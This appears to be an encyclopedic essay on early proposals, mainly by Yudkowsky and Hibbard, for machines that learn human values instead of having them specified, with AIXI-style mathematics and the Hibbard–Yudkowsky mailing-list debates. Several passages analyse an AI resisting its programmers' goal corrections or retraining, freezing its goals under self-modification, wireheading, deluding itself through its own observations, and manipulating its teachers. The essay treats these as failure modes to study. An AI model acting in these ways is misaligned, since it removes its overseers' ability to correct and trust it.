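# Learning values instead of specifying them in early AGI proposals

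## What it meant to specify an AI's goals, and what it meant to learn them

Value learning is the idea that a machine should learn what people value from evidence, such as examples, feedback or observed behaviour, instead of receiving a finished statement of human values from its designers. A few writers on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with intellectual abilities as broad as a person's, worked out early versions of the idea between 2001 and 2012 while arguing about Friendly AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) used that term for AI systems that benefit people and do not harm them, however far the systems advance beyond human ability.

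Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The Institute published his near-book-length essay itself, and much of the argument that followed took place on mailing lists. Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison attacked the Institute's plans in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), a message to two of those lists, AGI and SL4. In 2001 he had proposed using recognized human happiness to reinforce machines. A series of AGI conferences that began in 2008 gave the subject a more academic venue. The fourth, held in Mountain View in August 2011, accepted 54 of 103 submissions, including Daniel Dewey's *Learning what to value* (2011), which introduced agents that are uncertain which goal is the right one.

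The fear behind all this goes back to the statistician I. J. Good (1966). He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine, better than the cleverest person at every intellectual task. Since designing machines is one of those tasks, it could design even better machines, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky planned for a severe version, in which the machine went from takeoff to superintelligence in weeks or hours, had its own nanotechnology, and was built by programmers who had made basic philosophical errors. He called these assumptions conservative in the way that a bridge engineer is conservative when assuming too many heavy trucks, though he also thought a very fast takeoff was the most likely outcome. Under those assumptions, nobody can shut down a bad first version and try again. Other people on the lists doubted the timetable, and the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel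 suggested during the 2003 debate that disagreement about speed was one of its key points.

Great power is dangerous only when combined with the wrong goal, and the writers at the Institute thought wrong goals were very easy to produce. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) illustrates this with a "Golem Genie", which enforces any moral theory you give it, literally and throughout the universe. If you ask it to maximize pleasure, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure, each repeating one experience. If you ask it to minimize human suffering, it kills everyone painlessly.

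### Three ways to give a machine a goal

Specifying a goal means writing it down before the machine runs, as a set of rules or a formula that scores outcomes, and having the machine treat that text as final. Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics are the popular example. The advantage is that a designer can inspect the goal and try to predict the machine's behaviour from it. The drawback, which the Golem Genie thought experiment illustrates, is that the machine follows the text even where it fails to capture what the designer wanted. According to Stuart Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015), people proposed that agents learn their values during development, somewhat as children do, because values are difficult to code directly and a mistake could do damage.

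One way to learn a goal is from labelled examples. People label cases, say as friendly or unfriendly, and a program fits a rule that reproduces the labels and extends them to new cases. The designers then make this rule the machine's goal. A rule can match every example and still be wrong about new cases. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) described an AI that learns to make humans smile and ends up with a goal it could satisfy by tiling the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

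A machine can also learn its goal while it acts, with no separate training stage. It does something, receives feedback, revises its estimate of the goal and acts again. This matters because the machine's actions help determine what evidence it sees, so if it can influence its teachers, it can influence what it learns from them.

Reinforcement learning is a poor example of learning a goal while acting, though it looks like one. The program receives a numerical reward with each observation and learns to act so that the total reward is as large as possible, but its goal of getting reward never changes. Dewey built his case on this in *Learning What to Value* (2011), whose abstract notes that reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximize expected reward, which is not a human goal.

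### Yudkowsky's proposals also relied on learning

Yudkowsky wanted a design that people could understand before they ran it, but he never proposed to write out a list of human values. In 2001 he split the problem into content (which decisions are right), acquisition (a machine able to learn which decisions are right) and structure (a machine that wants to learn this). He thought content was a very small part of the work, and that theorizing about it was "worse than useless" without the other two. He wrote that with a good enough architecture, programmers might in theory need no formal account of friendliness, because they could answer the machine's questions about particular cases and let it generalize. He added that this would never happen in practice, since nobody could design the architecture without strong ideas about content.

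His main device was to treat the machine's top-level goals, which he called supergoals, as hypotheses. He showed why with the example of a machine that is certain of its three supergoals and whose programmers try to delete the third. The machine predicts that its future self will work for only two of its three present goals if it permits the change, and for all three if it prevents the change, so it prevents it. A machine that treats its list of goals as an approximate description of something outside itself can instead use the programmers' correction as information about what it is trying to describe.

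Yudkowsky worked this through with Bayes' rule. In his example, a machine gives some action X a 90 per cent chance of being friendly. Out of 100,000 possible worlds, X is friendly in 90,000, and the programmer types that it is friendly in 72,000 of those. X is unfriendly in the other 10,000, and the programmer mistakenly types that it is friendly in 100 of those. The machine should therefore raise its probability that X is friendly to 72,000/72,100, or 99.86 per cent, when it reads "X is Friendly". If the programmer types nothing, the probability still rises, to 95.24 per cent, because programmers in this model are more likely to comment on unfriendly actions than on friendly ones.

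This is learning from labelled examples while the machine runs. Yudkowsky also saw that it could fail. If a machine's supergoals simply shift whenever certain words are typed, then the keyboard input is the real goal, even if the adjustable numbers are called probabilities. The machine has to treat the typed words as evidence about something beyond the words themselves. In 2001 he took that to be, roughly, what all human minds have in common when they are superimposed, so that selfish preferences cancel out and altruistic ones add up.

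By 2004 Yudkowsky had replaced this with coherent extrapolated volition. He introduced it with the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a clear sense Fred wants box B. Coherent extrapolated volition extends this reasoning much further, to what humankind would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". These extrapolated wishes count only where they agree. Where they are too chaotic to predict, the young AI is to leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down.

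In the same essay, he argues against specifying an AI's goals directly. Human psychology has hundreds of drives, which can be written as components U₁, U₂, U₃ and so on of one large function. A designer who transfers the first ten to a machine fairly well has still left out U₁₁ to U₂₄₅. Such a machine might protect people from harm but take away their liberty.

Hibbard objected that only a superintelligence could apply the 2001 version's definition of friendliness, because doing so requires first studying the minds of most of humanity. Until one exists, the programmers choose what guides the machine's learning, and Hibbard thought this meant the corporations and governments that employ them would choose. He wanted public regulation of those choices. Yudkowsky did have an interim standard, respect for what each individual wants, and he designed his architecture to recover from programmers'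 errors. But the objection is still fair, because an organization that does not want its errors corrected has no reason to build that architecture.

Yudkowsky's and Hibbard's schemes both require designers to specify something in advance, so "specify or learn" describes their disagreement poorly. Yudkowsky's designers specify the procedure that extrapolates people's wishes, and Hibbard's specify the source of reinforcement. Dewey writes in *Learning What to Value* that his learners need "an idea of what constitutes evidence" about the unknown goal. A designer who has an AI learn values still has to specify the rule that turns evidence into values, and a mistake in that rule can do as much harm as a mistake in a list of values.

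### The mathematics of an agent with a goal

The later proposals share a mathematical framework that Marcus Hutter developed. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) describes it concisely. At each time step, the agent sends an action *a* to its environment and receives an observation *o*. The interaction history, *h*, is the sequence of all actions and observations so far.

Because the agent does not know what its environment is, it considers many programs that might be producing its observations and gives each a prior probability. The probability ρ(*h*) of a history *h* is the sum of the priors of all programs that would have produced the history's observations in response to its actions. As the history grows, programs that predicted wrongly are ruled out. The probability ρ(*o* | *ha*) of the next observation is the share of the remaining programs' total prior probability that belongs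 to programs predicting *o* after action *a*.

The goal is a utility function *u*, which gives every history a number between 0 and 1. A discount function *w* makes later steps count for less, for instance by multiplying by the same fraction at every step, so that the total stays finite. The value of a possible future history, judged from time *t*, is then

vₜ(*h*) = w(|*h*| − *t*) · u(*h*) + maxₐ vₜ(*ha*)

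vₜ(*ha*) = Σₒ ρ(*o* | *ha*) · vₜ(*hao*)

where |*h*| is the number of steps in *h*. In the first line, the value of a history is its own discounted utility plus the value of the best action available after it. The second line gives the value of an action as the average over the observations that might follow, each weighted by its probability. The agent takes the action with the highest value. That is all that "maximizing expected utility" means here.

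Reinforcement learning is the special case in which each observation contains a reward *r* and the utility of a history is its latest reward. The framework allows many other choices of *u*. Wyeth and Hutter believe that their paper *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is the first to rigorously formulate a general class of utility functions in this setting.

They also give an example small enough to work out by hand. An agent has two actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a one-half chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives, and the agent then receives no further rewards. (Halving all the rewards would keep them from exceeding 1 without changing the agent's choice.) The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

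| Policy | Expected discounted reward | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … | 1 |
| Always action 2 | 2·(1/2)·(1/2) + 2·(1/4)·(1/4) + … = 1/2 + 1/8 + … | 2/3 |

The agent takes action 1. If the rewards stay the same but the agent assigns action 2 a three-quarters chance of survival at each step, the total for action 2 rises to 1.2 and the agent switches. It also switches if the chance stays at one half but the reward for action 2 rises from 2 to 4, which brings the total to 4/3. An observer who sees only the switch cannot tell whether the agent's beliefs or its goal changed, and anyone trying to infer values from behaviour faces the same ambiguity.

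Hutter obtained AIXI by giving this agent a particular prior and a reward to maximize. The prior gives a program of *n* bits weight 2⁻ⁿ, so simple environments start out far more probable than complicated ones. AIXI weights every computable environment this way and plans perfectly against the mixture. No computer can run it, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) stresses, so it serves as an ideal and not as a design. Hutter proved that it maximizes expected reward under its own prior, but this does not guarantee good performance in the actual environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts a later result by Jan Leike and Hutter that AIXI may never learn to act well if it starts with a "dogmatic prior", which makes it nearly convinced that any departure from some arbitrary policy brings zero reward forever.

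### What a proof of friendliness would have to cover

The Singularity Institute described Friendly AI as AI with benevolent motivations that are "reliably stable under self-improvement". Hutter's optimality theorem proves none of the three things needed to show that a machine meets this standard: that its goal describes what people want, that it pursues the goal in the world, and that it keeps the goal when it rewrites its own program.

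The theorem takes the reward as given, so it does not show whether maximizing the reward would be good for anyone. No theorem could show that alone, because someone first has to state formally what people want, and a proof about that statement is only as useful as the statement is accurate. Yudkowsky offered his 2004 definition as poetry and said that making it work might be too hard technically.

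Pursuing a goal in the world is a separate difficulty, because *u* depends on the history, which contains only actions and observations. A machine that can tamper with its sensory input can raise its utility without changing the world. Researchers often call this wireheading when an agent secures its reward signal directly, and self-delusion when it alters its own observations so that they look better than the world is. Yudkowsky gave an example of wireheading in 2004, in which a machine aims at presses of a "reward button" and goes on to fill the solar system with ever-larger representations of its total reward. Muehlhauser and Helm therefore set reward maximizers aside and discussed machines whose utility functions value states of affairs.

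Self-modification looked more tractable. A machine that ranks futures by its present utility function will usually give a low rank to any future in which its successor pursues something else, and Steve Omohundro had argued in 2008 that AI systems would protect their utility functions for this kind of reason. Yudkowsky called the problem of keeping a goal fixed through self-modification relatively straightforward in theory. The framework above is poorly suited to proving that a goal would stay fixed, though, because the agent stands outside its environment and its actions cannot change its own program. A machine that reliably preserves its goal would also preserve a mistaken one, unless its designers had built correction into the goal itself. Hibbard proved in 2012 that, under some usual assumptions, agents will not choose to modify their utility functions, but he had only two worked examples,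 and no general proof, to show that an agent can avoid deluding itself.

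## Hibbard's proposal to reinforce machines with recognized human happiness

Hibbard came to the subject from computer graphics. *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2015) describes him as the principal author of the Vis5D and VisAD visualization systems. He published his first article on intelligent machines, *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), in a column that usually dealt with visualization. The article condensed a book draft, *Götterdämmerung* (2001), whose final version appeared in 2002. He thought people would build intelligent machines within about a hundred years, while the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected them in about thirty.

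Hibbard measured a mind by the number of people it could know well. A human can know about 200, while a machine that ran on the Internet's servers and talked with everyone could know billions. In *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines* (2002), he argued that such a machine could manipulate society in ways people would never understand. Since nobody would be able to follow its reasoning, he sought to make it safe through its values.

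### The design of 2001

In Hibbard's proposal, designers first train relatively simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They then hard-wire what those machines learned into a far more capable machine as its innate values. Human happiness reinforces the second machine's behaviour, and unhappiness discourages it. The machine learns how to behave without being given a list of tasks or prohibitions. It also learns to predict how happy people will be, so that a prediction can reinforce an action before the outcome arrives. Hibbard suggested adding predictions of health and wealth as further values.

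Hibbard called the resulting motive unconditional love for all humans. In Hutter's framework, this motive is a reward. At each step the recognizer turns the machine's observations into a number, and the machine acts to make the total large. Only the recognizer learns about values. It learns from examples and stops learning before the powerful machine starts. After that, the machine learns how to bring about happy people, but not whether that is the right goal.

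Hibbard thought it very dangerous to give the machine any values in its own interest. He worried that even a loving machine might want to be with people who want to be alone, so he proposed rewarding it when people want its company. He expected such a machine to make itself attractive without forcing itself on anyone. However, it could also get the same reward by making people depend on it.

### Emotions instead of laws

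Hibbard mainly criticised Asimov's Three Laws. He argued that any set of laws contains ambiguities and conflicts, so somebody has to judge how they apply. The laws protect nobody if machines judge their own cases, and the cases will be too complex for people to judge. He compared laws for machines with expert systems, AI programs that tried to produce intelligent behaviour from a fixed set of rules, and thought both failed because the world is too complex for any such set. He reasoned that judgement is itself an intelligent behaviour and that brains learn intelligent behaviour by reinforcement, according to emotional values, so a designer should start with the emotions.

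Hibbard also had a political reason for choosing happiness. Democracy treats people as the best judges of their own interests, and a machine that responds to their happiness lets them judge for themselves. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005), he considered a complex formula for human well-being but rejected it because letting each person express their own well-being does more for freedom.

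Hibbard's argument against laws is good when the laws restrain a machine with other goals. It supports the recognizer less well, because the recognizer is also a fixed standard that people choose before the machine runs. Hibbard worried about a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes, but a machine that seeks reward has just as much to gain from odd cases that satisfy its recognizer. Unlike the recognizer, a law also has a text that people can read.

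### Tracing delayed rewards to their causes

The temporal credit assignment problem is deciding which earlier actions deserve the credit or blame for a later reward. For example, a chess player who loses on the fortieth move may have made the mistake on the twelfth. Hibbard's poster *Why Are We Conscious?* (2002) says the problem is hard because the reward comes late, several actions precede it, and the causal relations between them are complex.

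Neuroscientists had found a mechanism in animal brains that solves the problem when the delay between an action and its result is short and predictable. Hibbard suggested that simulation lets brains use the same mechanism for longer delays. A brain with a model of the world can imagine an action and its result in quick succession, even if years would separate them in life. He thought consciousness was this simulator. His machines do not depend on that conjecture, but they do need a simulator that can predict human happiness far enough ahead to balance immediate gratification against the long term.

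Hibbard's *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004) explains that the model comes from processes that learn to predict what the machine's senses will report. Accurate prediction reinforces these processes. Other processes learn how to behave in the outside world, and only human happiness reinforces them. The paper also asks designers to weight long-term happiness heavily. Suppose an action makes someone happier by 1 unit today and unhappier by 0.1 on each of the next hundred days. A machine that halves the weight of each further day scores the action at about +0.9 and takes it. A machine that cuts the weight by one per cent a day scores it at about −5.3 and rejects it.

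In 2002 Hibbard expected machines to seek better simulations, which he considered safe because the simulations would serve their goal of human happiness. By 2005 he saw that a machine might take resources away from people to improve its predictions. He proposed that it add computing power only when its own model forecasts a net gain in human happiness, so the safeguard depends on a forecast by a machine with an incentive to acquire more resources.

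### Combining many people's happiness

Hibbard warned in the 2001 column against reducing a machine's values to a single number such as average happiness, because a machine could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people. He wanted the machine to resemble a mother, who values each child and puts her energy where the need is greatest. In 2004 he added a rule that the machine should keep counting people after they die, at the unhappiest possible value.

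Suppose nine out of ten people have a happiness of 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, the tenth has a happiness of 1, and the unhappy one is left to die.

| What the machine maximizes | Before the death | After the death |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the living | 7.3 | 8.0 |
| Average, with the dead counted at 0 | 7.3 | 7.2 |
| Happiness of the worst-off, with the dead counted at 0 | 1 | 0 |

Counting the dead removes the reward for killing, but it does not protect someone already at 0 unless the machine expects that person's life to improve.

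The last row combines the rule with another that Hibbard took in 2005 from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that people ignorant of their own place in society would want to do the most for whoever is worst off. Hibbard wrote that machines should likewise try to maximize the happiness of the least happy. Taken literally, the two rules do not work together. Once anyone has died, the least happy person is a dead one, whose happiness is fixed at 0, and nothing the machine does for the living can raise that minimum. Hibbard noticed a related problem, that living people whom nobody can console might absorb so much effort that the machine failed to serve anyone else. He hoped that with a superintelligence there would be no such people.

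Hibbard's 2004 and 2008 papers avoid this problem because they require only that unhappiness count for more than happiness. A reinforcement learner still needs a single number to learn from, and in 2008 Hibbard wrote about combining many minds' happiness into one reinforcement value. He objected to using the average as that value, but neither paper gives a formula to replace it.

### A recognizer that keeps learning

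Hibbard made his most important revision in the 2004 paper. He had come to think that a recognizer fixed in advance was less safe than one that keeps learning, because the world would change, especially under the influence of intelligent machines. The new design runs two sets of processes together. The first learns to recognize humans and their happiness, and its reinforcement comes from the agreement of the humans it currently recognizes. The second learns how to act, and its reinforcement comes from human happiness, as the first set currently judges it.

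In 2005 Hibbard added that people might alter their bodies with biology or prosthetics, which would make old classifications outdated. He also used relearning to answer critics who said that his machines would manufacture smiling dolls. He thought these critics were absurdly assuming that people could recognize humans better than a superintelligence could. Yudkowsky made a similar objection in 2006, with molecular smiley faces in place of dolls. In an open reply, Hibbard (2006) complained that Yudkowsky was attacking a design that newer papers had replaced.

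The revised design leaves much of value learning to people, who can correct the recognizer while the machine runs. But it is circular, because the machine relies on the people it recognizes to judge whether it is recognizing people correctly. If it starts out missing a group, such as people whose paralysed faces show little emotion, it does not receive their corrections. Anything it mistakes for a person can also influence the corrections. Hibbard did not explain how to choose the first set of people or how to settle disputes among them.

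*The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract* (2008), also by Hibbard, makes "the general human consensus" the standard for these classifications. Hibbard weighted unhappiness heavily to prevent a tyranny of the majority, in which most people want to oppress a few. But under this standard, a majority could decide who counts as human or whose distress is real, and so exclude the few before their unhappiness is weighted.

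### From happy faces to satisfaction with life

Hibbard also revised what the machine should value, choosing expressions of long-term life satisfaction. The 2005 paper cites as the reason psychiatrist Viktor Frankl's paradox of hedonism, which holds that people who strive for immediate pleasure do not find happiness, while people with a purpose outside their own pleasure do. Hibbard thought a good simulation model and heavy weighting of the future would capture long-term satisfaction.

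A machine could add up a person's momentary happiness over fifty years, but the total may not match how that person judges their life. People who call a hard life a good one are making a different kind of judgement, and a face shows only how someone feels now. Hibbard acknowledged that psychologists disagreed about the best definition of well-being, and he did not say how a recognizer would tell satisfaction with a life from a good mood.

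By 2008 Hibbard had made this value a term of a social contract. The laws, morals and conventions that form the existing contract are based on the assumption that everyone has roughly the same intelligence, similar motives and a limited life span, which technology would make false. He proposed that any mind that wants much more than normal human intelligence must, in exchange, value the long-term life satisfaction of all other intelligent minds. This condition applies to enhanced people as well as machines. In 2001 he had already suggested hard-wiring universal love into people who moved their minds into machines, and he expected constant reinforcement to make them unlearn their selfish emotions.

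### Whether reinforcement can carry human morality

Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued about the design on the SL4 list in December 2002, under the heading "FAI and SSSM". SSSM stands for the Standard Social Sciences Model, a view of psychology that Yudkowsky considered discredited because it underrates how much of human nature is innate. He accused Hibbard of relying on it and told him to read Steven Pinker. Hibbard (2002) answered in *Re: FAI and SSSM* that he had taken his ideas about selfishness and altruism largely from Pinker.

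Yudkowsky (2002), in his next message under the same title, gave an evolutionary argument. Human ancestors argued about motives and could deceive one another only imperfectly. He claimed that under these conditions evolution produced altruistic motives, along with a habit of finding altruistic excuses for selfish acts. People who gain enough intelligence or knowledge to see through their own excuses are left as genuine altruists. An AI has no such ancestry, so reinforcement alone would not produce this moral complexity, though its designers could transfer it directly.

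Hibbard (2002) replied that human morality, though complex, grows out of emotions and social interaction, and that machines valuing human happiness would interact with people and develop ethical systems in the same way.

Hibbard's reply explains how a machine could learn about human morality. To predict what makes people happy, it would have to model their loyalties, their sense of fairness and their reaction to betrayal, so it would learn the complexity of morality from the people it studied. But Yudkowsky's question was about the machine's motives, and on that question he had the better argument. A machine could understand fairness without valuing it, as a con artist does, and Hibbard's machine would care about fairness only as far as unfairness made people unhappy.

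Yudkowsky also asked about people with goals beyond happiness. Hibbard answered that achieving goals makes people happy, himself included. But this is true only when people find out whether they have achieved their goals. A father wants his daughter to actually be safe, but if he believes she is, his face looks the same whether or not he is right.

Hibbard and Yudkowsky were closer on moral progress. Yudkowsky wrote in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003) that a morality frozen in time would be deadly, since today's people are almost certainly barbarians by some future standard, and that a Friendly AI must understand moral improvement as well as people do. Hibbard also wanted the machine's values to evolve, by following what makes people happy as their own values change, but his machine would follow moral change for the worse as well as for the better.

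### Whether the values would survive self-modification

Yudkowsky's other objection in 2002 was that a machine running on reinforcement would freeze its goals as soon as it could rewrite itself. He pictured a machine that judges possible futures by how well they match its present goals. It also has a reinforcement module, which changes those goals when the machine senses certain events. If the machine considers deleting the module, it will do so, because keeping it would change its goals, and the goals it has at that moment will become permanent. The machine in his 2001 example protected its third supergoal for the same reason.

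Hibbard first replied that Yudkowsky must be assuming a crude learner with no simulation model. Yudkowsky said he had assumed a full simulation model and did not see how it changed anything. A simulation model does not help against this argument, because the machine uses the model to foresee that its goals will change.

Hibbard's second reply was better, arguing that the machine would predict how each change to itself would affect its values and avoid harmful changes, which would lock it into serving human happiness. He added that reinforcement learning is fundamental to how brains work, not an optional module, because a brain must keep learning as long as it cannot predict the universe perfectly. He noted that Goertzel had raised the opposite worry, that the machine's values would drift. Hibbard admitted that there was no way to prove they would not, but asked whether any sane mother would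 modify her brain to stop loving her children.

Yudkowsky described a machine in which reinforcement changes the goals, whereas Hibbard's 2001 design keeps the goal fixed and uses reinforcement to change only behaviour. A machine of Hibbard's design would expect to serve its goal less well if it deleted its ability to learn, so Yudkowsky's argument does not show why it would do this.

But it does apply to the 2004 design. A recognizer that keeps learning changes what the machine counts as happiness, just as Yudkowsky's module changes goals. If the machine judges futures by its present recognizer, and foresees that retraining will lower the scores of those it now prefers, it has a reason to prevent the retraining. Hibbard later recognized a conflict of this kind. A 2015 entry in *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, his running list of his own writings, quotes Armstrong's description of "a conflict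 between agents learning their future values and following their current values" and offers one of Hibbard's later designs as a way to avoid it. In 2002 Yudkowsky had pointed to a different remedy, the one in *Creating Friendly AI*, where the machine treats its goals as fallible statements about something outside itself.

### Grounded and ungrounded values

In May 2003 Hibbard moved from defending his own design to criticizing the Institute's. Builders following the Institute's guidelines were supposed to consider whether the causes behind an AI's goals were "valid" or "good", what the "programmers' intentions" were and what was "mistaken". Hibbard found no rigorous standard for any of these terms in the guidelines or the longer documents behind them. A company that wanted its machine to maximize profit could define them to suit itself. He used "grounded" to describe a value that the designer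 ties to something the machine can observe, such as a smile or a tone of voice.

Yudkowsky accepted part of this. He called *Creating Friendly AI* "confessedly incomplete" and wrote that a working theory would have to refer only to physical things, sensory information available to the AI and computations it knows how to perform. He also agreed that the theory had to specify how to teach the AI. But he denied that the loophole was the main danger, and feared instead that someone would get the definitions wrong. He argued that no guidelines could force an unwilling builder to make a Friendly AI, and that a builder who wanted something as "small and mean" as profit would not understand enough to get even that and might destroy the world by accident.

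Later in the same thread, Hibbard (2003) replied that Yudkowsky's criticisms would count against any grounded definition of values. He said the Institute had therefore chosen a goal with no grounding, which a designer could interpret at will.

Hibbard's criticism holds for the documents of 2003. Nobody can inspect a machine for "validity" without a test for it, and Yudkowsky had no finished test. Grounding provides a definite meaning, but it may be the wrong one. Hibbard also did not address the possibility that an observation can be evidence about a goal without being the goal. In Yudkowsky's example, a programmer typing "X is Friendly" is evidence about whether X is Friendly, just as a thermometer reading is evidence about a patient's fever, and cooling the thermometer does not cure the patient. Such a goal still needs a definite rule connecting the evidence to what it is evidence of, and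 Yudkowsky agreed that he did not have the full specification.

### A law with one permitted value

Hibbard wanted grounded values partly because a government could enforce them. Yudkowsky said he knew of no guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers understood the problem well enough to have written the guidelines themselves. He challenged Hibbard to describe one regulation, in enforceable detail, that would improve the odds.

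In his reply of 29 May, Hibbard (2003) drafted a regulation for any artifact that learns and performs at least *N* mathematical operations a second. Human happiness is the only initial value that may reinforce such a machine. "Learning" means that the system's responses to inputs change over time. "Human happiness" means the output of an algorithm that human behaviour experts have trained to recognize happiness in facial expressions, voices and body language. Hibbard guessed that *N* should be about 10¹⁵. Most weather models would fall below that limit, and they do not learn anyway. Harmless learning systems above it could apply for exemptions.

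He described a strict version of enforcement and a looser one. Under the strict version, only a government project could build learning machines above the limit, much as only governments may build nuclear weapons. The national academies of science and engineering would oversee reviews of every design. Chips faster than a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of *N* would detect when someone had joined them into a large cluster for a single problem, and would stop working without an inspection certificate. Police would recruit informers among AI designers, and treaties would set up an international inspectorate. Under the looser version, private projects could get licences, but inspectors would join their design teams and the designers would have to prove that they complied.

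Hibbard said that he had no experience of regulation or law enforcement, and he listed events that would upset his plan for regulation, such as a program reaching human-level intelligence with only 10¹¹ operations per second. He argued for regulation because he thought unsafe AI was highly probable without it. He had earlier cited nuclear power, where the public expects government workers to check designs for safety.

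The draft does show the benefit of grounding, since an inspector can check which signals reinforce a machine much more easily than whether its supergoal is "valid". Read strictly, though, the rule would ban Hibbard's own 2004 design, in which predictive accuracy is a separate reinforcement value. The rule also covers only *initial* values, not those a machine develops later.

Yudkowsky replied that "euphoride", an imagined happiness drug, would satisfy the definition, and so would quintillions of tiny mannequins. He added that the system would appear to work as long as the AI lacked the power to replace people. He said that if he were given to passing regulations, he would prohibit Hibbard's reinforcement architecture. Hibbard retorted that such a ban would ensure safety by eliminating intelligence.

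### The baby and its mother

Hibbard replied that only a stupid machine would make the mannequins. He had explained his reasoning on 11 May 2003, in his first reply to Yudkowsky that month (Hibbard, 2003). Babies love their mothers, he wrote, because of simple values about touch, warmth, milk, smiles and sounds. As a baby learns, its model of the world connects these to a rich set of values about the mother. He claimed that any truly intelligent AI that started with simple measures of human happiness would likewise come to associate happiness with family life, food and shelter, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness, hunger and drug addiction.

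The analogy supports one part of the design. A learner can start from a few crude signals and develop a detailed understanding that nobody wrote down, so designers do not need to list everything that makes people happy.

A baby that grows into a loving adult is poor evidence that the signals Hibbard named are enough to produce love, because by his own account babies start with much more. In his 2004 paper, he says that evolution gave human brains biases about the world that make their learning efficient. In his 2005 paper, he lists liking, gratitude, sympathy, guilt and shame among the values that reinforce social behaviour in people, and describes mental processes specialized for social obligation. His machine has none of these emotions, only the value for human happiness and the drive to predict accurately. A baby is also helpless and depends on its mother for warmth and milk, while a powerful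 machine could obtain its smiles from some other source.

Hibbard's account of the baby also conflicts with his account of stability. Grown children still love a mother who no longer feeds them, so their love has become a value in its own right. If a machine's learned values became independent in the same way, it would have new goals and, by Yudkowsky's argument about freezing, a reason to protect them from further reinforcement. If its learned values remained only predictions of the original signal, that signal would still control the machine, as Hibbard's reply about self-modification requires. But then a machine in the baby's place would stop valuing the mother as soon as something else produced the signal more reliably.

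Hibbard offered his own marriage as an example. He said he was motivated by the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, which he called a simple, grounded value, and that his model of the world never led him to consider giving her drugs or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. The example works against him, because a man who wanted only the sound would have no objection to the recording. Hibbard objected because he cared about his wife and could tell from her voice how she was. In September 2012 he published a note titled "The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column".

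## Whether a machine can learn the category of happiness from examples

In June 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter for a book on global catastrophic risks. The draft used Hibbard's 2001 design as its example of a technical failure, by which Yudkowsky meant code that runs exactly as written but does something its author did not expect. He imagined a neural network that has learned to tell smiling faces from frowning ones. He asked whether it would also accept a tiny picture of a smiley face, and whether a superintelligence that took its goal from the network would cover the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. The book came out in 2008, and in August of that year Yudkowsky extended the argument and answered Hibbard's objections in *Magical Categories*.

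Yudkowsky told Hibbard that many AI researchers had made similar mistakes, but mostly in conversation or email. The book's editors wanted Yudkowsky to quote named people, and Hibbard had published his version in a journal.

The essay makes two objections that readers often merge. The first is that the machine could learn the wrong concept from its examples and count molecular smiley faces as smiles. The second is that even a machine that learned exactly the concept its teachers had in mind would produce smiles in bulk by means they would hate. A better learner might avoid the first problem, but it would still have the second.

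### The tank detector

Yudkowsky introduced mislearning with a story about the US Army, which wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, and trained the network on half of each set. It then classified the remaining 100 photographs correctly. The Pentagon tried it on other photographs, and it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to detect the weather.

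Yudkowsky warned that the tank story might not be true. In a footnote to *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012), which reprints part of the chapter, he added that he could find no first-hand report. Gwern Branwen's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions from several decades, which differ on whether the network detected clouds, the angle of shadows or how the film was developed. Branwen concludes that the story is a legend. It probably grew out of a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked about some early research at a conference in the 1960s, and the researchers had built their data set to avoid the problem. The network in a similar story, which told wolves from dogs by detecting snow, did exist, but its makers had trained it badly on purpose to see whether people would notice.

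Regardless of the story, testing a classifier on held-back photographs shows how it will do on photographs from the same source, but guarantees nothing about others. Branwen accepts that this kind of bias is real but thinks the legend exaggerates it. The philosopher Colin Allen, whose commentary accompanies the 2012 reprint, first heard the story more than 25 years earlier and thought readers learned very little from it. He also complained that Yudkowsky jumps to a superhuman machine without explaining how a network of this kind would become one. The complaint is fair, because a machine built around explicit reasoning might go wrong in different ways from a trained one.

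### Why examples cannot settle a concept by themselves

Yudkowsky also made a more general argument by counting possible concepts. In machine learning, a concept is a rule that includes some examples and excludes the rest. His earlier essay *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* uses the small example of days that are good for playing tennis. A day has one of three kinds of sky and one of two values each for temperature, humidity and wind, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 possible days. Any set of these days is a possible concept, so there are 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 possible concepts.

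Suppose a learner gives all of these concepts equal weight. Each day labeled good or bad rules out half of the remaining concepts, so 2²¹ = 2,097,152 remain after three labels. But exactly half of those include any given unlabeled day, so the three labels give the learner no information about the other 21 days, and even 23 labels would give it none about the last day.

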